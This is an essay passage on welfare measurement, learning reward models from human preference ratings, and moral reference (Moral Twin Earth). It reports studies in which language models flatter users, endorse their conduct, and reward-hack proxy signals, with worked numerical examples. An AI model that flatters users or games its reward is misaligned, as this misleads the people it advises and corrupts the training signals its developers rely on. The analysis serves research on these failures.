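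Nozick thought we would refuse to enter the machine because we want to do certain things, not just feel as if we were doing them, and because we want to be a certain sort of person. We may want to be brave or kind, for example, and a body in a tank is neither. If he is right, a desire theorist can say that the woman wanted to write a novel but did not, and a list theorist can say that she lacks a real friend and a real achievement.

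But refusing to enter the machine is a choice, so Hausman's conditions apply to it too. Someone might refuse because she doubts the machine would work, or because her children need her, and neither reason shows that anything besides pleasure matters to her own welfare. Nozick asks us to set such worries aside, but that is hard to do. People also tend to prefer the life they already have. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, many said they would stay.

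Many others wanted to leave, however, and hedonism alone gives no reason to expect that. The thought experiment seems to weaken the case for hedonism without refuting it. A similar case can arise in the assistant's everyday work. Suppose the assistant tells a man that his dull novel is a masterpiece. He is delighted, so the conversation would look like a success in a perfect record of his pleasure, at least until a publisher rejected the novel.

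### Checking measures against one another

Psychologists cannot compare a questionnaire directly with welfare, so they check whether its results agree with other measures and with what they already believe about well-being. This is called construct validation. The Satisfaction with Life Scale is a widely used questionnaire with five items. According to Replication Index's *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale*, the 1985 article that introduced the scale reported correlations of 0.62 to 0.68 with two single-question measures.

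How much such agreement shows depends on whether the measures make the same mistakes. Take two equally good questionnaires, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and rescale everything to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each score is part welfare, $W$, and part error:

$$M_1 = aW + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,E_1, \qquad M_2 = aW + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,E_2$$

Here $a$ is the correlation of each questionnaire with welfare, which is what we want to know, and the errors are uncorrelated with welfare. If the errors correlate with each other at $c$, then the correlation between the questionnaires is

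$$\rho = a^2 + (1-a^2)\,c$$

If the two questionnaires correlate at 0.65, the formula gives these values for $a$:

| Correlation between the errors | Each questionnaire's correlation with welfare |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 | 0 |

In the last row, the questionnaires still agree just as well, although neither is related to welfare. Two surveys that the same person fills in on the same afternoon probably share a lot of error from sources such as her mood, her habit of giving high scores and any hopes she has given up. Agreement with a different kind of evidence, such as what her friends say about her or how well she sleeps, would be more convincing.

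Psychologists could in principle validate imperfect measures by balancing many sources of evidence, and Alexandrova and Haybron accept this logic in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*. They argue that in practice it doesn't produce valid measures, because researchers concentrate on statistical tests and avoid theory. In the Brains Blog's *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova complains that researchers mostly test well-being questionnaires against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour, and exclude philosophical knowledge as unscientific. This makes a value judgement about the nature of well-being look like a technical result.

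Adding philosophy could help researchers decide where to look for shared errors, though it won't produce agreement, since philosophers still dispute all three theories. Anyone who takes Sen seriously, for example, will want evidence about health and schooling that doesn't depend on what people have learned to expect. Alexandrova doesn't think scientists must settle the philosophy first. In *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science* (2017), she says that leaving a philosophical debate unresolved and moving on has been crucial in the history of science.

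In 3:16 AM's *On the Science of Wellbeing*, Alexandrova also doubts that a single construct of well-being suits every purpose. For a patient the day after surgery, doing well might mean sitting up and eating without much pain. A friend who asks how she is doing a year later wants to know about her work, her marriage and whether she is lonely. On this view, a questionnaire that works well on the ward might not answer the friend's question, and the measures suited to each purpose need not be rough versions of some better measure.

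In a discussion of that interview on Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, a commenter asked what to do if you must choose between promoting well-being as development economists define it and as developmental psychologists do. Another replied that this choice is a new context and needs its own, more general concept. This is reasonable, but it makes validation harder, because a measure that works in a clinic may not work for the general concept. A company that trains one assistant on ratings from conversations about health, jobs and relationships needs the general concept whenever it trades one kind of rating against another. Step 1 also depends on the general concept. If "welfare" means one thing on the ward and another a year later, the same act could reduce the patient's welfare in one sense and raise it in the other, and we couldn't yet tell from "wrongness is the reduction of welfare"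 whether the act was wrong.

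## What a machine learns from these signals

Whatever measure of welfare a company chooses, step 3 of the argument depends on how a system is trained on it. In one common training procedure, people first see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a number, $r$, so that the numbers predict people's picks.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the standard version. The chance that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

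$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is the logistic function of $r(A) - r(B)$. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Developers look for the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable. They then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write answers with high rewards.

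No step in this procedure refers to welfare. People may have picked an answer because it helped them, was short or agreed with them, and $r$ reflects each of these reasons to the extent that it affected their choices.

The zero point of $r$ is also arbitrary, because adding 10 to every reward leaves the differences the same. Someone who has to choose between two pieces of bad advice can reliably pick the less harmful one. The reward model will then score that piece higher, but the score doesn't show that she would have been better off with no advice. This matters because step 1 is about acts that *reduce* welfare. Developers could add a reply that gives no advice to the options, but they would then have chosen a baseline, as the cousins' trustee had to.

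### Two rewards that fit the same choices

Suppose each answer has some amount of welfare, $w$, and flattery, $f$, and that the two rose together, point for point, in all the comparisons. A reward model that learned $r = w$ would predict people's choices well. A model that learned $r = w + 2f$ would too, because it ranks those answers in the same order. Its differences are three times as large, so it predicts more decisive choices, but dividing its rewards by three makes the fit identical, so more comparisons of the same kind can't separate the two models.

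They disagree about answers in which welfare and flattery come apart. Suppose the student who is thinking of abandoning her degree could get either of these:

| Answer | Welfare | Flattery | $r = w$ | $r = w + 2f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Flattering | −1 | 3 | −1 | 5 |

Both reward models had perfect records on the earlier data, but an assistant trained on the first would give her the blunt answer, and one trained on the second would give her the flattering answer, which harms her.

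A developer who suspects this can ask people to compare answers like these two. The first reward model predicts that about 95% will choose the blunt answer, and the second, once divided by three, predicts about 27%. If most people choose the flattering answer, the second model was right about the raters, so the learner has learned exactly what the signal varies with and the fault lies in step 2. But the test works only for features the developer thinks of, and answers also differ in length, tone, confidence and much else.

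Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that observing more of people's behaviour cannot remove. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and must infer both parts. But every reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because for each one some planner turns it into exactly those actions.

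When Lonnie drinks a glass of milk, we naturally say he wanted to feel better and was wrong about what would help. But he may simply have wanted to drink milk, and made no mistake. Or he may have wanted to feel worse, but planned exactly as an ordinary person who wanted to feel better would. His later switch to clear drinks doesn't show which explanation is right, because we can explain it in the same three ways.

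The third story is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't exclude it as needlessly complicated if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person. The third story is about as short as the sensible one, since it only reverses the sign of both the goal and the planner. The second is shorter, because a person who wants precisely what he does has no biases to describe. These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, and there is no settled account of which languages are reasonable. The resulting error can also be large, because whatever a machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the machine fall short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

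To get further, we need assumptions about people's goals or planning that the observations don't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The logistic formula makes one by treating people's mistakes as random, so that the better answer is always more likely to be chosen. If raters repeatedly make the same mistake, such as overrating flattery, the reward model records the mistake as something they value.

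Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". The comparison seems a little loose, because what Lonnie wants is a psychological fact. He could also tell us how he felt the next morning, which would give us evidence besides his behaviour. To use that evidence, we have to assume that feeling better is good for him, or at least that he wants it. Almost everyone would grant this, but we don't learn it from watching what he drinks. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that they must share such assumptions.

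### Pooling the choices of different people

Companies usually fit one reward model to choices from many people, who may want different things. OpenAI writes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality can't suit all of them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model isn't given, such as who is choosing. In their example, a company's assistant helps school students apply to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Because the company trains the assistant on users' choices, the assistant mentions the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but the poorer students lose information they badly need.

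Suppose, for example, that 80% of users are well off and each lose 1 unit of welfare when an answer covers the grant, while the poorer 20% each gain 10 units. Covering the grant raises average welfare by 1.2 units. But users prefer the answer that leaves it out in 80% of comparisons, so the fitted reward for covering it is lower by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. The figure would be the same if each poorer student gained 1,000 units, because a choice between two answers doesn't show how much welfare is at stake.

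With more than two answers, the results can be stranger. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned rewards rank answers by their *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers, and the name comes from a voting rule. Suppose 60% of users prefer $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, and the other 40% prefer $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$:

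| Answer | Against $A$ | Against $B$ | Against $C$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| $B$ | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| $C$ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks $B$ first, although most users prefer $A$ to $B$. If the company had left $C$ out of the data, $A$ would have ranked first. The welfare that people get from $A$ and $B$ can't depend on whether $C$ was included, so the learned reward doesn't measure welfare here, even if every choice perfectly reflected the chooser's welfare.

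Raters can exploit this too. If the users who like $A$ best claimed to prefer $C$ to $B$, the average for $B$ would fall to 40% and $A$ would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

### Goodness in a single respect

One person's choice can also depend on several considerations, which $r$ compresses into one number. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* discusses which moral notion such a number could express. The paper rules out rightness, because rewards come in degrees and an act is either right or wrong. It also considers moral reasons, which vary in strength. But there are usually several reasons for and against an act, and a promise and a harm seem to be different kinds of reason, which we can't always add together.

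According to the paper, the best match is goodness *in a respect*. Smoking a cigarette is good for you in one respect, because it gives you immediate pleasure, and bad in another, because it damages your health. Going for a run may be uncomfortable but healthy. A standard reward allows for only one respect in which an act can be good, which the paper describes as strange. A separate moral reward doesn't help, since it would also be a single number.

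A hedonist can easily reply that there is only one respect. On this view, health matters because of how people will feel later, so we should want a single number. Developers who disagree could still get a single number by adding separate scores, such as one for health and one for pleasure. That might produce a sensible ranking, but the learner receives only the total. Honest, mildly useful advice and very comforting, slightly dishonest advice might both score 3, and the learner couldn't tell them apart by their rewards.

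On the paper's account, rightness applies only when a system maximises its reward over time. An act is then most naturally called right if it belongs to the best *policy*, the best overall rule for what to do in each situation. By that standard, an assistant that gave good advice when slightly better advice was available would have acted wrongly. So would the trustee who rented out the flat because the best option meant paying for a new roof herself. People who think we may sometimes do less than the best would need a reward that gave the same number to every permissible option, and someone would first have to decide which options were permissible.

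### Searching for the highest score

A reward model can be a fair guide to the answers people usually see and still mislead a system that searches for the highest score. Suppose an answer's score, $X$, is its true value, $V$, plus an error, $\varepsilon$. If the value and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0, then the expected value of an answer that scores $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid X = x] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, x$$

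where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of the value and the error. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 above the mean has an expected value of only 2, because answers with very high scores tend to be lucky as well as good. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The developer gets half of what the score promised, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so choosing the highest score is still the best she can do.

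The result changes if very large errors are more common than in a bell curve. Suppose the value and the ordinary error both have a standard deviation of 1, but one answer in a thousand contains a trick that raises the standard deviation of its error to 10. For example, the answer might tell the user that he is a genius, which delights some people and annoys others.

| Score | Expected value, ordinary errors only | Expected value, with rare large errors |
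|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

An answer that scores 8 is almost certainly one of the tricks, so its score is hardly any evidence of its value. If the error has a heavy tail, which roughly means that extreme errors don't become rare very quickly, the expected value of the highest-scoring answers can fall back to the average, in which case the search gains nothing.

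A developer could easily miss this, because the tricks lower the overall correlation between score and value only from 0.71 to 0.69, and only about one answer in 5,000 scores above 8. Someone who checked a few hundred answers would probably see nothing wrong. But training makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever the reason for their scores.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a definition of *reward hacking*. They start with a base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which represents how a system behaves before anyone optimises it. A proxy reward counts as reasonable if it has a positive correlation with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$, optimised for such a proxy, earns less true reward than the base policy did:

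$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Here $R$ is the true reward and $J$ is the average amount of it that a policy earns over time. The definition excludes proxies that never tracked the true reward, and it excludes optimisation that improves the true reward less than hoped. So the mild case above isn't reward hacking, because the chosen answers still have more value than average.

In one simulation, self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The designer wants short journeys and rewards high average speed, which usually goes with them. The optimised cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway speeds up while the drivers stuck on the ramps never arrive. The true reward, which depends on total commuting time, is about 25 times worse than under the base policy.

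Laidlaw and colleagues also tested language models. Nobody can compute the true value of every answer, so they used a method from Gao and colleagues (2022), in which a large reward model stands in for the true reward and a smaller, less reliable one is the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37 on the large model, but its score fell to 9.16 after unrestricted training on the small one. This is good evidence that a learned reward can become unreliable under optimisation. It is weaker evidence about welfare, because the large model is itself a proxy learned from people's preferences.

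These results matter for step 2 as well as step 3. A correlation between ratings and welfare describes the conversations people were having when it was measured. Training on the ratings changes those conversations, so the correlation may no longer hold.

### Approval and users' interests

OpenAI trained the sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a signal that looked useful in advance. According to OpenAI, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The company believes that the changes in this version together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

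OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision. Because the account is a company's review of its own mistake and not an experiment, we can't use it to determine how much the thumbs data contributed. It does show that user approval can fail both as a training signal and as a check on the result.

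In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

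In one of their experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with an AI system that was randomly assigned to endorse or disapprove of what they had done. People whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the system again. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts where the forum had judged them to be wrong, and the effects on willingness to repair the relationship were larger.

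Training a system on those quality ratings would have pushed it towards endorsing people. Whether this would have reduced anyone's welfare is less certain. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do straight after the conversation, not what they did or how the relationship turned out. They had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral answers as agreement, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving system making people unusually apologetic. In the real conflicts, some participants may also have had nothing to apologise for. But the results do suggest that the ratings leave out the welfare of the other person in the conflict.

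People also choose flattery when they can compare it directly with the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So they don't seem to have mistaken flattery for good advice. They were choosing a companion, and a company would be wrong to treat their choice as a judgment of the advice.

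In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared ratings with accuracy and with the quality of people's work. They tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two sycophantic versions instructed to put agreement and support first to different degrees, and a baseline with no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed them to change their answers to factual questions, the objective version ended up with 81.9% correct, the baseline with 59.6% and the most sycophantic with 8.7%. On ordinary questions without pressure, all four did about equally well.

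In a study of 200 people who discussed policy questions, the objective version got the worst ratings. Average satisfaction with it was 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the baseline, and people found it less respectful and less trustworthy. In a separate study, 198 people each used one of the four versions to improve their emails. Another language model graded the finished emails as about equally good in every group.

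These studies show that approval can fall while a useful property rises, but they don't show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and their instructions may have changed the model's warmth as well as its willingness to disagree. Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately in one experiment and found no significant effect on rated quality, so tone may not be the main explanation. The emails could have been equally good because flattery did no harm there, or because writing to a customer service department was too easy to reveal any harm.

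Users also didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline. If this holds more widely, a little flattery increases approval but more doesn't increase it further, so a reward such as $w + 2f$ exaggerates the danger. However, the baseline was already fairly sycophantic, which may have left little room for ratings to rise.

Data from real comparisons also suggest that the pressure toward validation is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of people's choices between answers and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the preference for validation was often greatest where agreement was appropriate. Rewarding agreement might be correct in many conversations, but a reward model trained on such data would go wrong if it also rewarded agreement when the user was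 mistaken.

Validation may even be part of what makes some people better off. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes some users who described ChatGPT's validation as a real support during mental illness or after trauma, and others who complained that its feedback became meaningless once they realised it would validate anything. A hedonist should take the first group seriously, though the first group's comfort might not last if they realised this too.

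### What the remedies achieve

The most obvious remedy is to ask people later. Lonnie would have rated the milk good after an hour and terrible the next morning. OpenAI said in its first statement about the GPT-4o update that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Cheng and colleagues recommend training systems for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, but they didn't test this.

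Their own findings suggest one reason to doubt delayed ratings. Someone who leaves a conversation convinced that he was right about a quarrel may still be convinced, and grateful for the advice, a month later. A delayed rating helps when the rater eventually suffers the harm and recognises it. But other events may also have influenced his rating by then, so the developer needs more ratings to learn the same amount, and busy or disappointed users may never reply.

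Using several signals can reduce error, provided that they don't all make the same mistakes. Return to the case where value and error have equal variance, and average $k$ signals whose errors correlate with one another at $c$. The expected value of an answer whose average score is $x$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \bar{X} = x] = \frac{x}{1 + c + (1 - c)/k}$$

For an answer with an average score of 4, this gives:

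| Number of signals | Correlation between errors | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.7 |

Four signals of welfare with independent errors are together much more accurate than one, but if half the error is shared, even an unlimited number of signals is less accurate than four independent ones. Thumbs, star ratings and return visits probably share much of their error, since a flattered user is likely to give a thumbs up, leave a high rating and come back.

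The weight given to each signal also matters. OpenAI already used several signals, and adding another seems to have made things worse by reducing the influence of the best one. After the episode, the company promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its scores were good. This relies on people noticing problems that the scores don't reflect, as some of the expert testers had begun to do.

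Siththaranjan and colleagues propose handling disagreement between users by learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict without any information about it. When they also made the reward model lower its rating of answers whose scores were widely spread, it was much less likely to favour answers to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. In the college example, the method might reveal that users disagree about the Pell Grant. Someone would still have to decide that the poorer students' need was more important, and a rule that avoided disputed answers might even count against mentioning the grant.

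The remedy with the clearest numerical results is to limit how far optimisation can take a system from its base policy. Developers of chatbots commonly do this with a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution of answers differs from the old one. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different measure, the $\chi^2$ divergence, which punishes a system more heavily for doing things that the base policy would almost never do. If the proxy and the true reward have correlation $\rho$ under the base policy, they prove that

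$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - \rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1. If the divergence is 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the formula allows the true reward to fall by 0.25. So the same gain on the proxy is more trustworthy when the system has changed less to get it.

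In the language-model test, the base policy scored 16.37 and the policy trained without a penalty scored 9.16. The penalties prevented this drop but produced only a small gain over the base policy, with best scores of 16.81 for the KL penalty and 16.94 for the $\chi^2$ penalty. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, the best penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In a pandemic simulation, where the proxy ignored the political damage caused by restrictions, the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the corresponding improvement.

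To use the guarantee, a developer needs to know how well the proxy correlates with the true reward. If the true reward is welfare, she can check the proxy only against other imperfect measures. She also needs a base policy worth staying close to. The baseline model that Naveed and Fain tested agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, where a neutral model would agree about half the time. A penalty that kept a new system close to that model would tend to preserve the model's flattery.

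## What a learner's word "wrong" would refer to

An assistant that learns from ratings might tell a user that lying to his sister would be wrong, and it isn't obvious what "wrong" refers to there. The four-step argument doesn't depend on the answer, because it requires only that something in the learner vary with wrongness. But a thing can vary with a fact without referring to it, as the number of rings in an oak varies with the tree's age. Conversely, a slaveholder who said that helping a runaway was wrong was talking about wrongness, although his verdicts were a terrible guide to it.

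How the user should take the assistant's advice depends on what its word "wrong" refers to. If it refers to wrongness, the sentence about his sister is true or false in the way he expects, but if it refers to something else, the sentence might be true and still not answer his question.

### Boyd's theory of reference

Boyd, who identified goodness with a cluster of human goods, also proposed how a word like "good" could refer to that cluster. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) quotes his definition, which is roughly that a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include ways of recognising clear instances, passing on roughly true beliefs, and deferring to experts. When they connect a property to a word in this way, the property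 *causally regulates* the word's use.

People in the Middle Ages could usually recognise water, taught their children that it puts out fires, and asked well-diggers where to find it, so H2O regulated their use of the word "water". Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ, which the inhabitants call "water". He thought that their word referred to XYZ and ours to H2O, even in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart.

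The theory suits synthetic naturalists, who need to explain how a moral word can refer to a natural property that doesn't appear in its definition. The theory also explains how people with very different moral beliefs can be talking about the same thing. Two physicists may disagree about almost everything to do with electrons, but if electrons regulate how they both use the word "electron", they are both referring to electrons.

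It also lets us investigate what goodness is by investigating what regulates our use of "good". David Brink, another Cornell realist, credits John Bennett with the worry that if a word refers to whatever its first users named, historians should be able to settle moral disputes by finding out what those people had in mind. Brogaard and Slote answer on Boyd's behalf that probably nobody ever deliberately named rightness. In Boyd's view, human needs have regulated moral words mostly without anyone noticing, and working out what people really need is partly an ethical question. This answers Bennett's worry, but it also makes the method of inquiry less purely scientific than it first appeared.

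### A word that disapproval regulates

Imagine a simple program that has never read any human writing. It labels pieces of advice "wrong" or "not wrong", and its only feedback is users' disapproval. After a month, users disapprove of 95 of every 100 pieces of advice that it labels "wrong", and 70 of those 100 leave somebody worse off. After a year, the figures are 99 and 68.

On Boyd's theory, the change matters more than either month's figures. Feedback is bringing the label closer to what users dislike, and nothing is bringing it closer to what harms them. So disapproval regulates the label, and the label refers to being disapproved of. When the program labels a blunt but useful warning "wrong", the label is correct, because users disapproved of the warning. Nearly all the program's "wrong" labels could be correct without any of them being about wrongness, unless wrongness is just disapproval,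 as some relativists think.

A critic who replied that the warning wasn't wrong would not be contradicting the program, because her word "wrong" would refer to wrongness and the program's label would refer to disapproval. That seems correct for a program this crude, since its developers could have called the label "X17" and lost nothing. But the same reasoning has consequences that are hard to accept when applied to people who use "wrong" to decide how to live.

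### Moral Twin Earth

In 1991, Horgan and Timmons adapted Putnam's story into Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide what to do and to praise and blame one another. But different properties regulate the words on the two planets. Suppose a consequentialist property, such as producing the most net happiness, regulates "right" on Earth. On the twin planet, the property is deontological, meaning it concerns the kind of act rather than just the results. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* uses Kant's test as the example. Twin Earthlings favour options they could will everyone to take as a universal law, and resent people who take options that fail this test.

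Brogaard and Slote imagine a meeting between Oscar, from Earth, and Twin-Oscar. A dictator will shoot ten people unless you shoot one of them yourself. You pick one at random and shoot, and the other nine live. Oscar says this was right, and Twin-Oscar says it wasn't.

Oscar and Twin-Oscar seem to disagree about whether you should have shot anyone. But if causal regulation determines reference, both of them are correct, because Oscar's word refers to producing the most happiness, which shooting one person did, and Twin-Oscar's refers to failing Kant's test, which it also did. They would be talking past each other, like two friends who argue about whether to meet at "the bank" when one means a building and the other means the side of a river.

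The contrast with water strengthens the objection. If chemists from Earth and Twin Earth argued about whether "water" contains hydrogen, they would stop once they realised there were two liquids. But Oscar and Twin-Oscar could find out exactly what regulates each other's use of "wrong" and still have just as much to argue about. That is hard to explain if each man's "wrong" refers to the property that regulates his use of it.

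In their 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons tell a similar story about Martians who would settle on a different moral theory from ours after ideally careful reflection. If the two species met, traded and learned each other's languages, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about ethics. Horgan and Timmons call the causal theory "chauvinistic" because it ties the meaning of moral words too closely to how one group happens to use them.

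They think the problem may also arise among humans. Putnam once described a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who thought that all government spending on welfare, even on public schools, was morally impermissible. Both philosophers had thought hard about the question and knew the relevant facts, so perhaps they had different moral standards. If different properties regulated their moral words, the causal theory implies that they didn't really disagree about public schools. Boyd could reply that the two men learned their words from the same community, so the same property regulated both men's words and at least one of them was mistaken. This reply is plausible for two colleagues, but it doesn't work for two planets, whose inhabitants learned their words from different communities.

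### Ways of answering the objection

Janice Dowell questions whether our reactions to Moral Twin Earth are evidence of anything. In Putnam's story, we judge whether *our* word "water" applies to XYZ, and competent English speakers should be good at that. In the moral version, we judge what a word means in an imaginary foreign language, and speaking English well doesn't qualify us to do that. Horgan and Timmons compare intuitions about meaning to the intuitions about grammar that linguists rely on, which can be wrong but are often powerful evidence. The comparison gives their case only limited support, because a native speaker's intuitions about grammar are evidence about her own language.

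Other critics doubt the intuitions for different reasons. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk them, and Horgan and Timmons replied in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also mentions Wisdom's argument that the intuitions are too unstable to support either side.

But even if we distrust our judgement about the foreign word, Oscar favours shooting and Twin-Oscar opposes it, so they are in conflict whatever their words refer to. Two people who want to spend their only free evening in different places are in conflict even if neither has said anything false. A defender of Boyd could say that we notice this kind of conflict and mistake it for a disagreement about a shared subject. That would rescue Boyd's theory of reference, but the part of a moral dispute that people care about most would no longer depend on what "right" refers to.

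Copp looked for ways naturalists could escape the objection. One is to say that a good translation need not preserve reference exactly. We might translate a Martian word as "right" because it does the same job in Martian life, even though it refers to a slightly different property. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, answer that Copp's efforts only make the difficulties more obvious. Loose translation explains why we would translate the Martian word as "right", but not why the two sides would keep arguing after noticing that their words refer to different properties.

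Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson instead deny that the words on the two planets must refer to different properties. They think some properties are easier to refer to than others, so a word can refer to one of them even when another property fits people's use slightly better. For example, people who often mistook pyrite for gold were still using "gold" to refer to gold. "Gold or convincing pyrite" would have fitted their habits better, but it is a much less natural category. If rightness is especially easy to refer to, the words on both planets may refer to it, in which case people on at least one planet make many mistakes about what is right.

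This gives Oscar and Twin-Oscar something to disagree about. However, we would need a reason to think that one moral property stands out as gold does, and producing happiness doesn't look obviously more or less natural than passing Kant's test. The proposal would also change the verdict on the labelling program. Reducing welfare is arguably a more natural property than annoying the users of a particular product, so perhaps the program's label refers to reducing welfare. If so, about a third of the advice it labelled "wrong" was mislabelled, because that advice would not have reduced anyone's welfare.

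Brink changes the theory of reference. On his view, people who use moral words intend to pick out whatever properties matter for justifying characters, actions and institutions to one another. Oscar and Twin-Oscar share this intention, so they can disagree about which properties those are. Brink adds that the property regulating a person's word is the one that would guide her judgements if her general and particular moral beliefs fitted together ideally well. Brogaard and Slote object that this makes an act right if and only if she would believe it was right under those conditions, an odd view for a realist. They admit that Brink might accept this equivalence without saying that moral truth consists in it, but they doubt that this would help him.

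### Criticising one's own community's word

Sinhababu's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports, can be made without imagining another planet. Suppose a town's use of "wrong" has long followed its hostility to marriages between people of different religions. One resident says that such marriages govern how the town uses "wrong" but shouldn't, because there is nothing wrong with them. She may be right or mistaken, but she isn't contradicting herself, as she would be if "wrong" just referred to whatever regulates its use in the town. Relativists face a similar difficulty, because people can also say without contradiction that their community disapproves of something it shouldn't. Dowell's reply doesn't answer this objection, since the resident speaks our own language.

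Boyd could answer that the hostility influences the word without regulating it in his sense, because regulation requires a tendency towards truth over time, and the town might eventually correct its mistake. But the resident could believe that her neighbours would never change and still think they were mistaken. A better answer is that a sentence can be false without being contradictory. Someone who had never heard of the causal theory could say that H2O regulates our use of "water" but isn't water, and she would be wrong without contradicting herself. Even so, the theory would imply that the resident's remark was false if the hostility really did regulate the word, and it seems quite possible that her remark was true.

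A developer might complain that ratings govern the labelling program's use of "wrong" but shouldn't. Her complaint is easier to make sense of, and it is consistent with the causal theory, because she is using her own word to criticise how the program uses its word.

### Where a language model gets its words

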